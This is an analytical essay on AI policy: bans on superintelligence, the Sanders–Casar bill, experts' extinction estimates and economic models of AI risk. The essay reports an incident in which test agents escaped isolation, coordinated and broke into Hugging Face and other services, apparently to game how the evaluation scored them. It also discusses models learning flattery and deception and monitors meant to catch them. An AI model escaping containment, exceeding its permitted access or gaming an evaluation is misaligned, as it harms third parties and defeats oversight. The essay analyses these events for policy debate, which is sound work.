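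A prohibition would also give governments broad powers to locate every large group of chips, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people at a private company might control an aligned superintelligence. As precedents, they cite the United States' existing inspections of nuclear facilities, export controls and restrictions on publishing nuclear research.

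Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years without having avoided any danger. The proposed council is also a concern because two governments would have the most influence over a rule that binds everyone else. The paper suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. These would help, but publishing more about inspections might also help someone evade them.

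### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 made the demand for a prohibition much more prominent. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got onto the internet, passed messages to one another and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other online services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

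Sanders and his allies cited the incident as evidence that companies cannot control what they build. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office quoted some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and criticized OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. His office also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

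A few striking messages out of tens of thousands are poor evidence of what the agents were like in general. The break-in is much better evidence, because it shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own systems and did not notice for days. It most directly supports strict containment rules. Using it to support a ban on superintelligence also requires assuming that developers will not learn to contain more capable systems as fast as they build them. The incident makes that assumption more plausible, but it fell short of loss of control, because the agents were trying to do well on a test and people stopped them.

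### Hinton's briefing and the Sanders–Casar bill

On 16 September 2026, Sanders hosted a private briefing on AI for senators of both parties. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would speak for an hour. No one from the large AI companies was on the programme. Because the briefing was private, it has no official transcript, unlike the 2023 hearing.

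A week later, on 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They had announced it on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders had cited the 2025 statement in an earlier bill to halt construction of AI data centres.

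The new bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, companies would need the government's permission to develop or distribute the most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Bengio and Russell asked the Senate for such licensing in 2023. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

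Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, so the ban might have applied to a product already on sale. The version they introduced covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test.

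The table compares the bill with the statement and the draft treaty.

| | 2025 statement | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards more capable general AI | Superintelligence; also advanced AI until rules exist |
| When the prohibition ends | After scientific consensus and public support | When the risks are no longer catastrophic, perhaps after decades | Never for superintelligence |
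| Who decides | Not specified | A council led by the United States and China | Congress for the ban, the new department for the pause |
| Other countries | Not specified | Chip tracking, inspections and sanctions | Export controls, and agreements still to be negotiated |

A later Congress can repeal even a permanent law. But if scientists found a safe way to build superintelligence and the public approved, the statement's reason for the prohibition would no longer apply. Building it would still be a crime under the bill until Congress changed the law, either with the president's approval or by overriding a veto.

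Signing the statement therefore doesn't commit a scientist to the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, names OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz as supporters, but not Hinton, Bengio or Russell. Hinton took part in the briefing before the sponsors introduced the bill, so his participation wasn't an endorsement of it. Bengio would have a particular reason to hesitate, because LawZero is trying to build advanced AI that people can trust, and the bill would outlaw that work if the AI became capable enough.

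The bill was still in committee late in the year, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again demanded the ban. TechRadar reported that he plans to revive the bill in the new Congress. Casar said in September that it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back the House and Senate in November. Trump could still veto the bill if both houses passed it.

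Two days before the speech, Altman and Brockman had proposed a different rule. Phillips quotes them as wanting "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers passing each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In one way, this proposal is closer to Russell's account of the 2025 statement than the Sanders–Casar bill is, because it would make further progress depend on proof of safety. But it assumes that companies will build superintelligence, and it would require neither scientific consensus nor public consent.

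## Do the demands match the extinction probabilities the scientists state?

In November 2026, Sanders repeated his call for a ban on superintelligence and cited Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams. If the chance is anywhere near that, a law that removed even a small part of it would be worth trillions of dollars, so the scientists' demands are easy to justify financially if the rules work. It is harder to explain why people who believe in such a risk settled for SB 1047, and even harder to show that the probability is more than a guess.

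### What have they said?

| Scientist | Date | Probability | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Russell | | No figure of his own | | |
| LeCun | 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated |

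Hinton's 2024 figure was higher than his earlier estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). In the 2026 interview, the number came from the BBC presenter. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the presenter asked Hinton whether the chance was above 10% (NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026)). Hinton replied that 10% seemed reasonable and that 1% would be "very foolish", but also that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

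Bengio's figure, which Scher and colleagues quote, may include disasters that most people survive, so it is not directly comparable with Hinton's. Russell has said how small the risk ought to be, but he did not estimate the actual risk in his Senate testimony. He prefers to point out that the developers see a significant chance of extinction. Amodei, for example, has given a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

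LeCun's figure comes from lists of such estimates in the press, together with his remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out. The two claims differ, because at 1 in 100 million a year, the asteroid risk over 30 years is about 1 in 3 million, some 300 times smaller than 0.01%.

Hinton reportedly said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he quotes 10% to 20% in public to take account of colleagues who worry less. Someone whose own impression was 50% would arrive at about 15% by giving it a weight of 30% and giving the other 70% to the view of people who think the risk is close to zero.

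The lower figure is more useful to legislators, who have no reason to trust Hinton above every other expert. But it already takes the sceptics' views into account, so legislators should not discount it again by, for example, averaging Hinton's 15% with LeCun's estimate.

### The risk per year

If the risk of extinction is 10% over 30 years and the same every year, the chance of surviving a single year is the thirtieth root of 0.9, or about 0.9965. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.35%. If the 10% applies to one decade, the yearly risk is about 1.05%.

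Even 0.35% is about 35 times the US working figure for damage to a reactor core, 12 times the accident target for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, and 350,000 times the looser of Russell's limits for extinction. But Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, not an engineering calculation. The risk is also unlikely to be constant. If it begins only when someone builds a superintelligence, it could be almost nothing for 20 years and then about 1% a year.

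### What is a small reduction worth?

US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes. Suppose a law cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. For 330 million Americans:

330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives

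330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

There is no widely accepted estimate of what SB 1047 or the later state laws would cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, claimed in 2021 that the draft act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Other researchers disputed that estimate, which mostly concerned high-risk uses rather than frontier models. As a rough guess for a frontier law, suppose ten developers each spend $100 million a year on tests, audits and security for 30 years. The total is $30 billion, and the benefit is 110 times as large.

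The law might also slow the economy. Spread over 30 years, $3.3 trillion is $110 billion a year, or about 0.4% of American GDP. A law that reduced GDP by more than this would cost more than it was worth, ignoring interest and the lives of people in other countries. SB 1047, under which developers would have assessed their own models, would probably have cost far less than 0.4% of GDP. A long prohibition could cost much more, so it would have to remove much more of the risk to be worthwhile.

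The next table shows what happens if the law still removes 1% of the risk but the risk is smaller. It includes two estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events.

| Risk without the law | Expected American lives saved | Value | Worth $30 billion? |
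|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Hinton's upper figure, Bengio) | 660,000 | $6.6 trillion | Yes |
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion | Yes |
| 3% (AI experts) | 99,000 | $990 billion | Yes |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 12,540 | $125 billion | Yes |
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 330 | $3.3 billion | No |
| Any, if the law has no effect | 0 | $0 | No |

A cheap law is worth its cost at the superforecasters' probability of extinction as well as at Hinton's. At LeCun's probability, it would have to remove 9% of the risk, rather than 1%, to be worth $30 billion, although it might still pay for itself by preventing ordinary cyberattacks.

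The assumption that the law removes 1% of the risk matters as much as the probability of extinction, and there is even less evidence for it. A legislator can't work out the law's effect from Hinton's 10% estimate. If companies only write down what they already do, the law may not reduce the risk at all. It could also do harm if it gave people false confidence or moved development to less careful companies.

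None of these calculations counts people who have not been born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments should take this approach. They reason that counting the vast number of future people could justify extreme sacrifices by those now alive, and that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

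### Jones's models of risk and growth

Jones asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk if it develops AI anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. In some of his scenarios the best amount is zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

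This supports Bengio's demand for much more safety research more directly than it supports licences, because Jones models spending that reduces risk. Even 1% of American GDP would be about $280 billion a year, and researchers probably could not spend that much well.

An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether to develop AI at all. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by a share *g* each year but kills everyone with probability *δ* each year. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as

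*δ* × *v* < *g*

In the United States *v* is about 6, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain from growth, so people should continue. With a risk of 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

As people grow richer, *v* rises, because another year of life is worth more when it is comfortable and an extra dollar adds less to their well-being. So even at a 1% risk, they should eventually stop. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of additional consumption declines, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

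| Yearly risk | Risk aversion | How long to use AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 years | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | Not at all | 0% |

The absurd-looking result in the first row depends on the assumption that people never come close to having enough. With a coefficient of 1, Jones's imaginary society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption. With a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite wealth has limited value, so the society becomes much more cautious. The main exception is an AI that also cures diseases, because longer lives don't lose their appeal as extra consumption does and can therefore justify a larger risk.

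Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", but one can put Hinton's figure into the same formula. With a risk of 0.35% a year, growth of 10% and a coefficient of 2, the best choice is to use AI for about 14 years and accept a total risk of about 5%. So a person could agree with Hinton about the danger and still reject an immediate halt. But 10% is extraordinary growth. If AI produced growth of only 2%, the expected loss of 2.1% would be slightly larger than the gain, and stopping immediately would be best.

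The model also leaves out time to make AI safer, which is what the scientists want most. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* lets society pause AI and lets the economy grow without it in the meantime. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since waiting no longer means giving up all growth.

### Do they ask for too little?

If SB 1047 had removed 1% of a 10% risk, the remaining risk would have been 9.9%, or nearly 33 million expected American deaths. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They find it inconsistent to tolerate such a chance when governments strictly regulate nuclear plants, where a disaster is hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. On this view, someone who believes Hinton's figure should not have settled for a bill that let developers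 judge their own models.

One reply is that the scientists could support only what legislators might pass. In an invented example, a treaty would reduce the extinction risk by 5 percentage points but has a 1% chance of adoption, while a state law would reduce it by 0.1 points and has a 50% chance. Each would reduce the risk by 0.05 points in expectation, so a weak law can be as good a use of a campaigner's time as a strong treaty.

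A related reply is that a law is worth passing if the benefit of reducing the risk outweighs the law's drawbacks, even if much risk remains. A patient with a dangerous illness should take a cheap drug that helps slightly, unless it stops her from getting a better one. This is a good defence of supporting SB 1047, but not of asking for nothing more.

A year after the veto, the scientists went further and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. They had also defended the bill as a first step, but that helps only if there is time to pass stronger rules afterward. Hinton recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. If he is right, a law like the one in Illinois, whose audits begin in 2028, comes too late to lead to anything stronger.

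The October 2026 letter on containment raises the same difficulty. Hinton and Bengio signed it on the day The Guardian published an interview in which Hinton said people had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The letter asks for international standards, which would be useful but are far less than Hinton's timetable seems to require. They make sense as one demand among several, and as one that people who reject his probabilities could also support.

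### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess, and that nobody can estimate existential risk from AI by a method that would convince a sceptic.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no previous event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or whether people will control it, so estimates rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters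 put it at 1% or less. The participants argued for months and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other forecasts does not show that someone's estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reasonably reliably with a common scoring method. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make extinction forecasts, which would raise the average estimates.

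This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement, and it applies to every dollar figure in the tables above. It is less clear that the objection favours leaving AI development unrestricted. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the existential risk, but they don't offer a proven method for that forecast either. They partly answer this in advance by placing the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but the unreliability of the numbers does not establish that principle.

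They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and better security against theft probably qualify, but a ban on superintelligence does not. However, requiring policies to meet this standard would rule out most precautions against rare disasters. For example, fire insurance would be a waste of money if fires never happened, but people buy it because they can't be sure of that.

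Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction depends on what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection would be a terrible mistake. A legislator needs to compare the risk with and without a particular law, but the scientists' figures don't include that comparison.

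Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping the numbers but separating evidence from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. But the three hidden sides might all have stars too, so the die could have stars on as many as four sides in six, which Lohn calls Plausibility. Judging only from the visible sides, you would put the probability of a star at one in three, and that single number would hide how little you know about the die.

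In the same way, an expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction may have strong evidence on both sides, or almost none. Hinton seems much closer to having almost none, since he says that nobody can estimate the risk well. Lohn would have legislators also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For loss of control to a superintelligence, the evidence is weak on both sides. That is a good reason to fund research and to demand evidence from developers, but it doesn't justify a precise calculation of a ban's value.

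### Hinton's bus

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in the Guardian interview that he was not predicting anything specific. He said he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing (Common Dreams).

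His reply answers one part of Huang's complaint. A 10% estimate is not a prediction that something will happen, and people sensibly avoid dangers that probably will not occur. Most people would also refuse the bus at a 1% risk, so Hinton could have overestimated the danger tenfold and still have a point.

But the passenger in his example has been told the probability, presumably by someone who has inspected the bus. Huang, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has a comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI. Hinton needs some reason to think the risk is not tiny, and his own remarks are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, it is hard to see why 1% would be very foolish, especially when most of the superforecasters in the tournament gave lower estimates.

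Someone who refuses to board a bus, like someone who cancels a flight, gives up little. But a patient who would probably die without an operation might well take a bus with a 10% chance of crashing if it were the only way to reach the hospital. People who expect AI to cure diseases see the choice more like the patient's. However, a company that builds a dangerous superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who objected, whereas a bus passenger risks mainly his own. This difference strengthens the case for a public rule, but it doesn't settle whether the rule should require inspections, require stronger safeguards or ban such systems.

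## Do the policy positions follow from beliefs about alignment difficulty?

The policy positions follow only partly from beliefs about alignment difficulty. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard has a reason to fear advanced AI, but the case for binding rules also depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, whether people could recover from a failure, how companies behave under competition, and what regulators can check. Bengio has become much more hopeful about alignment since 2023, but he still wants AI companies to slow down.

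### The argument in five premises

The scientists' testimony, letters and articles add up to roughly this argument:

1. Developers may soon build AI that is capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. No known method assures that such a system will act as its designers and users intend.
3. If it does not, people may be unable to reverse the damage.
4. Competition keeps companies from waiting until they have such a method.
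5. Regulators can tell safer conduct from less safe conduct.

Therefore, governments should impose binding rules that apply before companies deploy such systems.

Only premise 2 concerns alignment difficulty. People who accept it can still reject the conclusion by denying another premise or by thinking the rules would do more harm than they prevent.

If dangerous systems are many decades away, legislators can wait for better tests, and a law written now might regulate the wrong technology. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony*, was especially worried about human-level AI within five years because scientists, regulators and international organizations would probably need longer than that to prepare. However, legislators can write a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability, such as a licensing rule that begins when a model can copy itself onto other computers. Until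 then, developers would have to do little more than run the tests, so legislators don't need a confident forecast to pass it.

If people could always undo the damage, recalls and lawsuits would be enough, as they are for most products. If companies were willing to wait, voluntary commitments might be enough. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition therefore does not prevent every pause, but this one came only after the agents had got out. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, so they evidently did not expect their employers to manage it alone.

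The premise about regulators is in tension with the one about alignment, because if nobody can verify that a system is aligned, a regulator can't either. The argument still holds because regulators can instead judge a company's conduct, such as how well it isolates and protects its models. These checks are less reassuring to someone who thinks the main danger is a model's hidden goals rather than a company's carelessness. A ban avoids much of this problem because regulators only have to recognize that a system is too powerful. This is one reason deep pessimism about alignment tends to lead to support for bans.

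Finally, suppose a reliable alignment method existed. A binding rule could still be useful, because the method might be expensive and a company that skipped it could undercut its rivals. But legislators could simply require the method, as they require brakes on cars, and would have no reason to delay or ban aligned systems for fear of losing control of them.

### Misuse as a separate argument

The risk of misuse can replace premise 2. If a capable model will help some of its users kill many people, governments have a reason to require developers to test it before release, protect its weights and check who their customers are. Better alignment could make this danger worse, because a model that reliably does what its user intends will also help a terrorist.

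In his Senate testimony, Bengio listed the scenarios that worried him most, with deliberate misuse first and loss of control third. The risk of misuse alone can justify most of SB 1047, but it is a much weaker reason to ban a superintelligence that a trustworthy owner would not share.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and some 20 colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper that bears mainly on the first premise. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less.

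*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organization GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It adds that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Because a company can run many copies of one system, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and these could then help build better successors.

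Whether this loop accelerates depends on the return to research effort, *r*. In a simple model with a fixed supply of chips, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger workforce. The time each doubling takes, as a share of the time the previous one took, is then

2^(1/*r* − 1)

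If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if it is larger, each takes less time than the last. According to a Chinese news report, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. In the simple model, each doubling would then take 11% to 28% less time than the one before. The paper also calculates that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

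This assumes that AI takes over all the research and that the returns stay as high as in the past. The paper acknowledges that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, as the Greek site InfoCom reported. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but considered the resulting acceleration and its risks less well understood. Outsiders' evidence of automation also comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. So the paper makes it plausible that dangerous systems will come soon, which is all the first premise requires, but it doesn't show that they will.

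Most of the proposals concern competition and what regulators can see. They include auditors inside frontier companies, mandatory reports on how much research AI is doing, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. Other suggestions are a speed limit on capability growth, isolated networks for AI research, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for loss of control. Someone could support most of these measures while being unsure how hard alignment is, because a moderate difficulty matters more when people have less time to correct mistakes.

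### Which rule fits which degree of difficulty?

Beliefs about alignment matter more for the choice between rules than for the choice between rules and no rules.

| How hard is alignment? | Rule that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable with effort | Mandatory tests and liability | Good methods are within reach, and companies need a reason to use them |
| Solvable, but not yet | Delay until developers can prove that their systems are safe | Researchers need time, and companies need a reason to support them |
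| Perhaps unsolvable | Prohibition | Waiting may never produce evidence of safety |

Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of escaping human control, and each year of research cuts this risk by a tenth. Waiting five years would reduce it to about 12%. If research made no progress, the risk would still be 20%, and only a lasting prohibition would remove it. But if known methods had already cut the risk to one in a billion, waiting would reduce it by almost nothing.

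A delay is also more useful if alignment researchers mostly need time to develop theories. If they must experiment on more capable systems, a rule against building those systems will slow their work too.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Putting the burden of proof on developers helps here because the rule's effect depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, developers can soon provide the proof, and the rule works like a mandatory test. If it is hard, the rule delays them, and if it is impossible, the rule becomes a permanent ban. This helps explain how scientists with different hopes for alignment could sign the same conditional prohibition in 2025. The rule still requires someone to recognize a good proof.

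### Bengio and LawZero

According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to solve the problem. He said he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His confidence comes from his work at LawZero on "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand and predict the world rather than act in it.

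The design responds to a problem Russell explained to the senators in his 2023 *Written Testimony*. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and people write with goals such as persuading a reader or keeping a job. A model may pick up such goals, and Russell warned that nobody knows how to find out what they are. LawZero's researchers add that rewarding a model for answers users like may teach it to seek approval, at first through flattery and later perhaps through deception.

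LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two remedies. The developers teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human text without adopting the writers' goals and biases. They also never reward it for the effects of its answers. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the prediction withdraw their money. An AI rewarded for published forecasts that came true could learn to make alarming, self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's training is supposed to give its system no such incentive, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. Separate code would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers it classified as too risky.

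*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training encourages this. But the argument relies on semantic and engineering assumptions, and a developer would have to show that a real system meets them. The argument is a reason for hope but does not yet provide the assurance that is missing according to premise 2.

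Scientist AI also doesn't make the agents that companies sell safer. Bengio wants it to monitor them, but he has said that the monitor must be "at least as smart" as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore need resources on the scale of the frontier companies. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the grant will help pay for more researchers and for computing infrastructure in Canada.

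Bengio's beliefs about alignment difficulty don't fully determine his politics, since he has become more hopeful about alignment without accepting milder rules. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence less than five months after launching LawZero, and many LawZero contributors signed too, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In October 2026 he wrote that LawZero lacks time and people, and that he did not expect sufficient government regulation to come soon enough. His position is consistent because he has not become more hopeful about competition, and a safe design protects nobody while companies race to build a different kind of AI.

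### Russell, Hinton, Amodei and LeCun

Russell's position best matches the middle row of the table. He expects researchers to develop provably safe AI eventually, so he has reason to think a delay would end. A permanent ban would make little sense on this view.

Hinton's views on alignment explain less of his policy position, since he hopes AI can be given maternal instincts but has no settled method. In 2023 he doubted that anyone would stop AI development, but he could still sign the call for prohibition without contradicting himself if he meant that governments should stop it, not that they would. The September 2026 paper fits this reading, since it includes plans for a world in which nobody has stopped AI development. On 3 October he wrote on X that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon,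 董 reported. His urgency may therefore have more to do with timing than with a change of mind about alignment.

Amodei accepts much the same premises as Bengio, who described Amodei's speech to the UN Security Council as very similar to his own. Yet Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models. They disagree about how to respond to competition. In Bengio's account, each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI before the others because only it would use the technology morally, and American companies also argue that China must not reach it first. Bengio rejects both arguments.

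A developer can consistently want a law that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone, just as a government can support a disarmament treaty without disarming first. Bengio's historical example shows the danger of this position. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and Bengio wrote that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Amodei's position would be more convincing if he consistently backed rules strong enough to stop his own company, but Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the government power to block releases that he has asked for.

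LeCun mostly denies the first premise for current technology. HotNews.ro reports that he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, and its article *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. He accepts that safety requires design work but rejects rules on research. His optimism about that work would put him in the first row of the table, where tests and liability make sense, yet he opposed SB 1047, which relied largely on both. His views on timing and open-source AI explain his opposition better than his view of alignment does.

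### What surveys of researchers show

These cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and stated extinction probabilities are a poor substitute for a survey about alignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that such estimates combine judgements about timelines, alignment difficulty, governance and possible failures. One person might think alignment has a 50% chance of failing but see an 80% chance that governments will prevent the dangerous system from being built, which leaves a 10% risk. Another might be certain that companies will build it but think alignment has a 10% chance of failing. Both would give the same estimate, but the first person's depends on governments acting.

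Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. So beliefs about control are correlated with views on how fast AI should advance. But the results concern attitudes to AGI, not laws, and someone who wants AGI soon might still support strict liability. The influence could also run the other way, if people who want AGI soon persuade themselves that they could control it.

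Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that research. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, including one by Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. This counts somewhat against his explanation, though reading one short text is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

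Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. Fewer than one in ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Policy came up more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it captures the danger people care about. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare", and a third thought early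 limits would block useful work and late ones would be useless.

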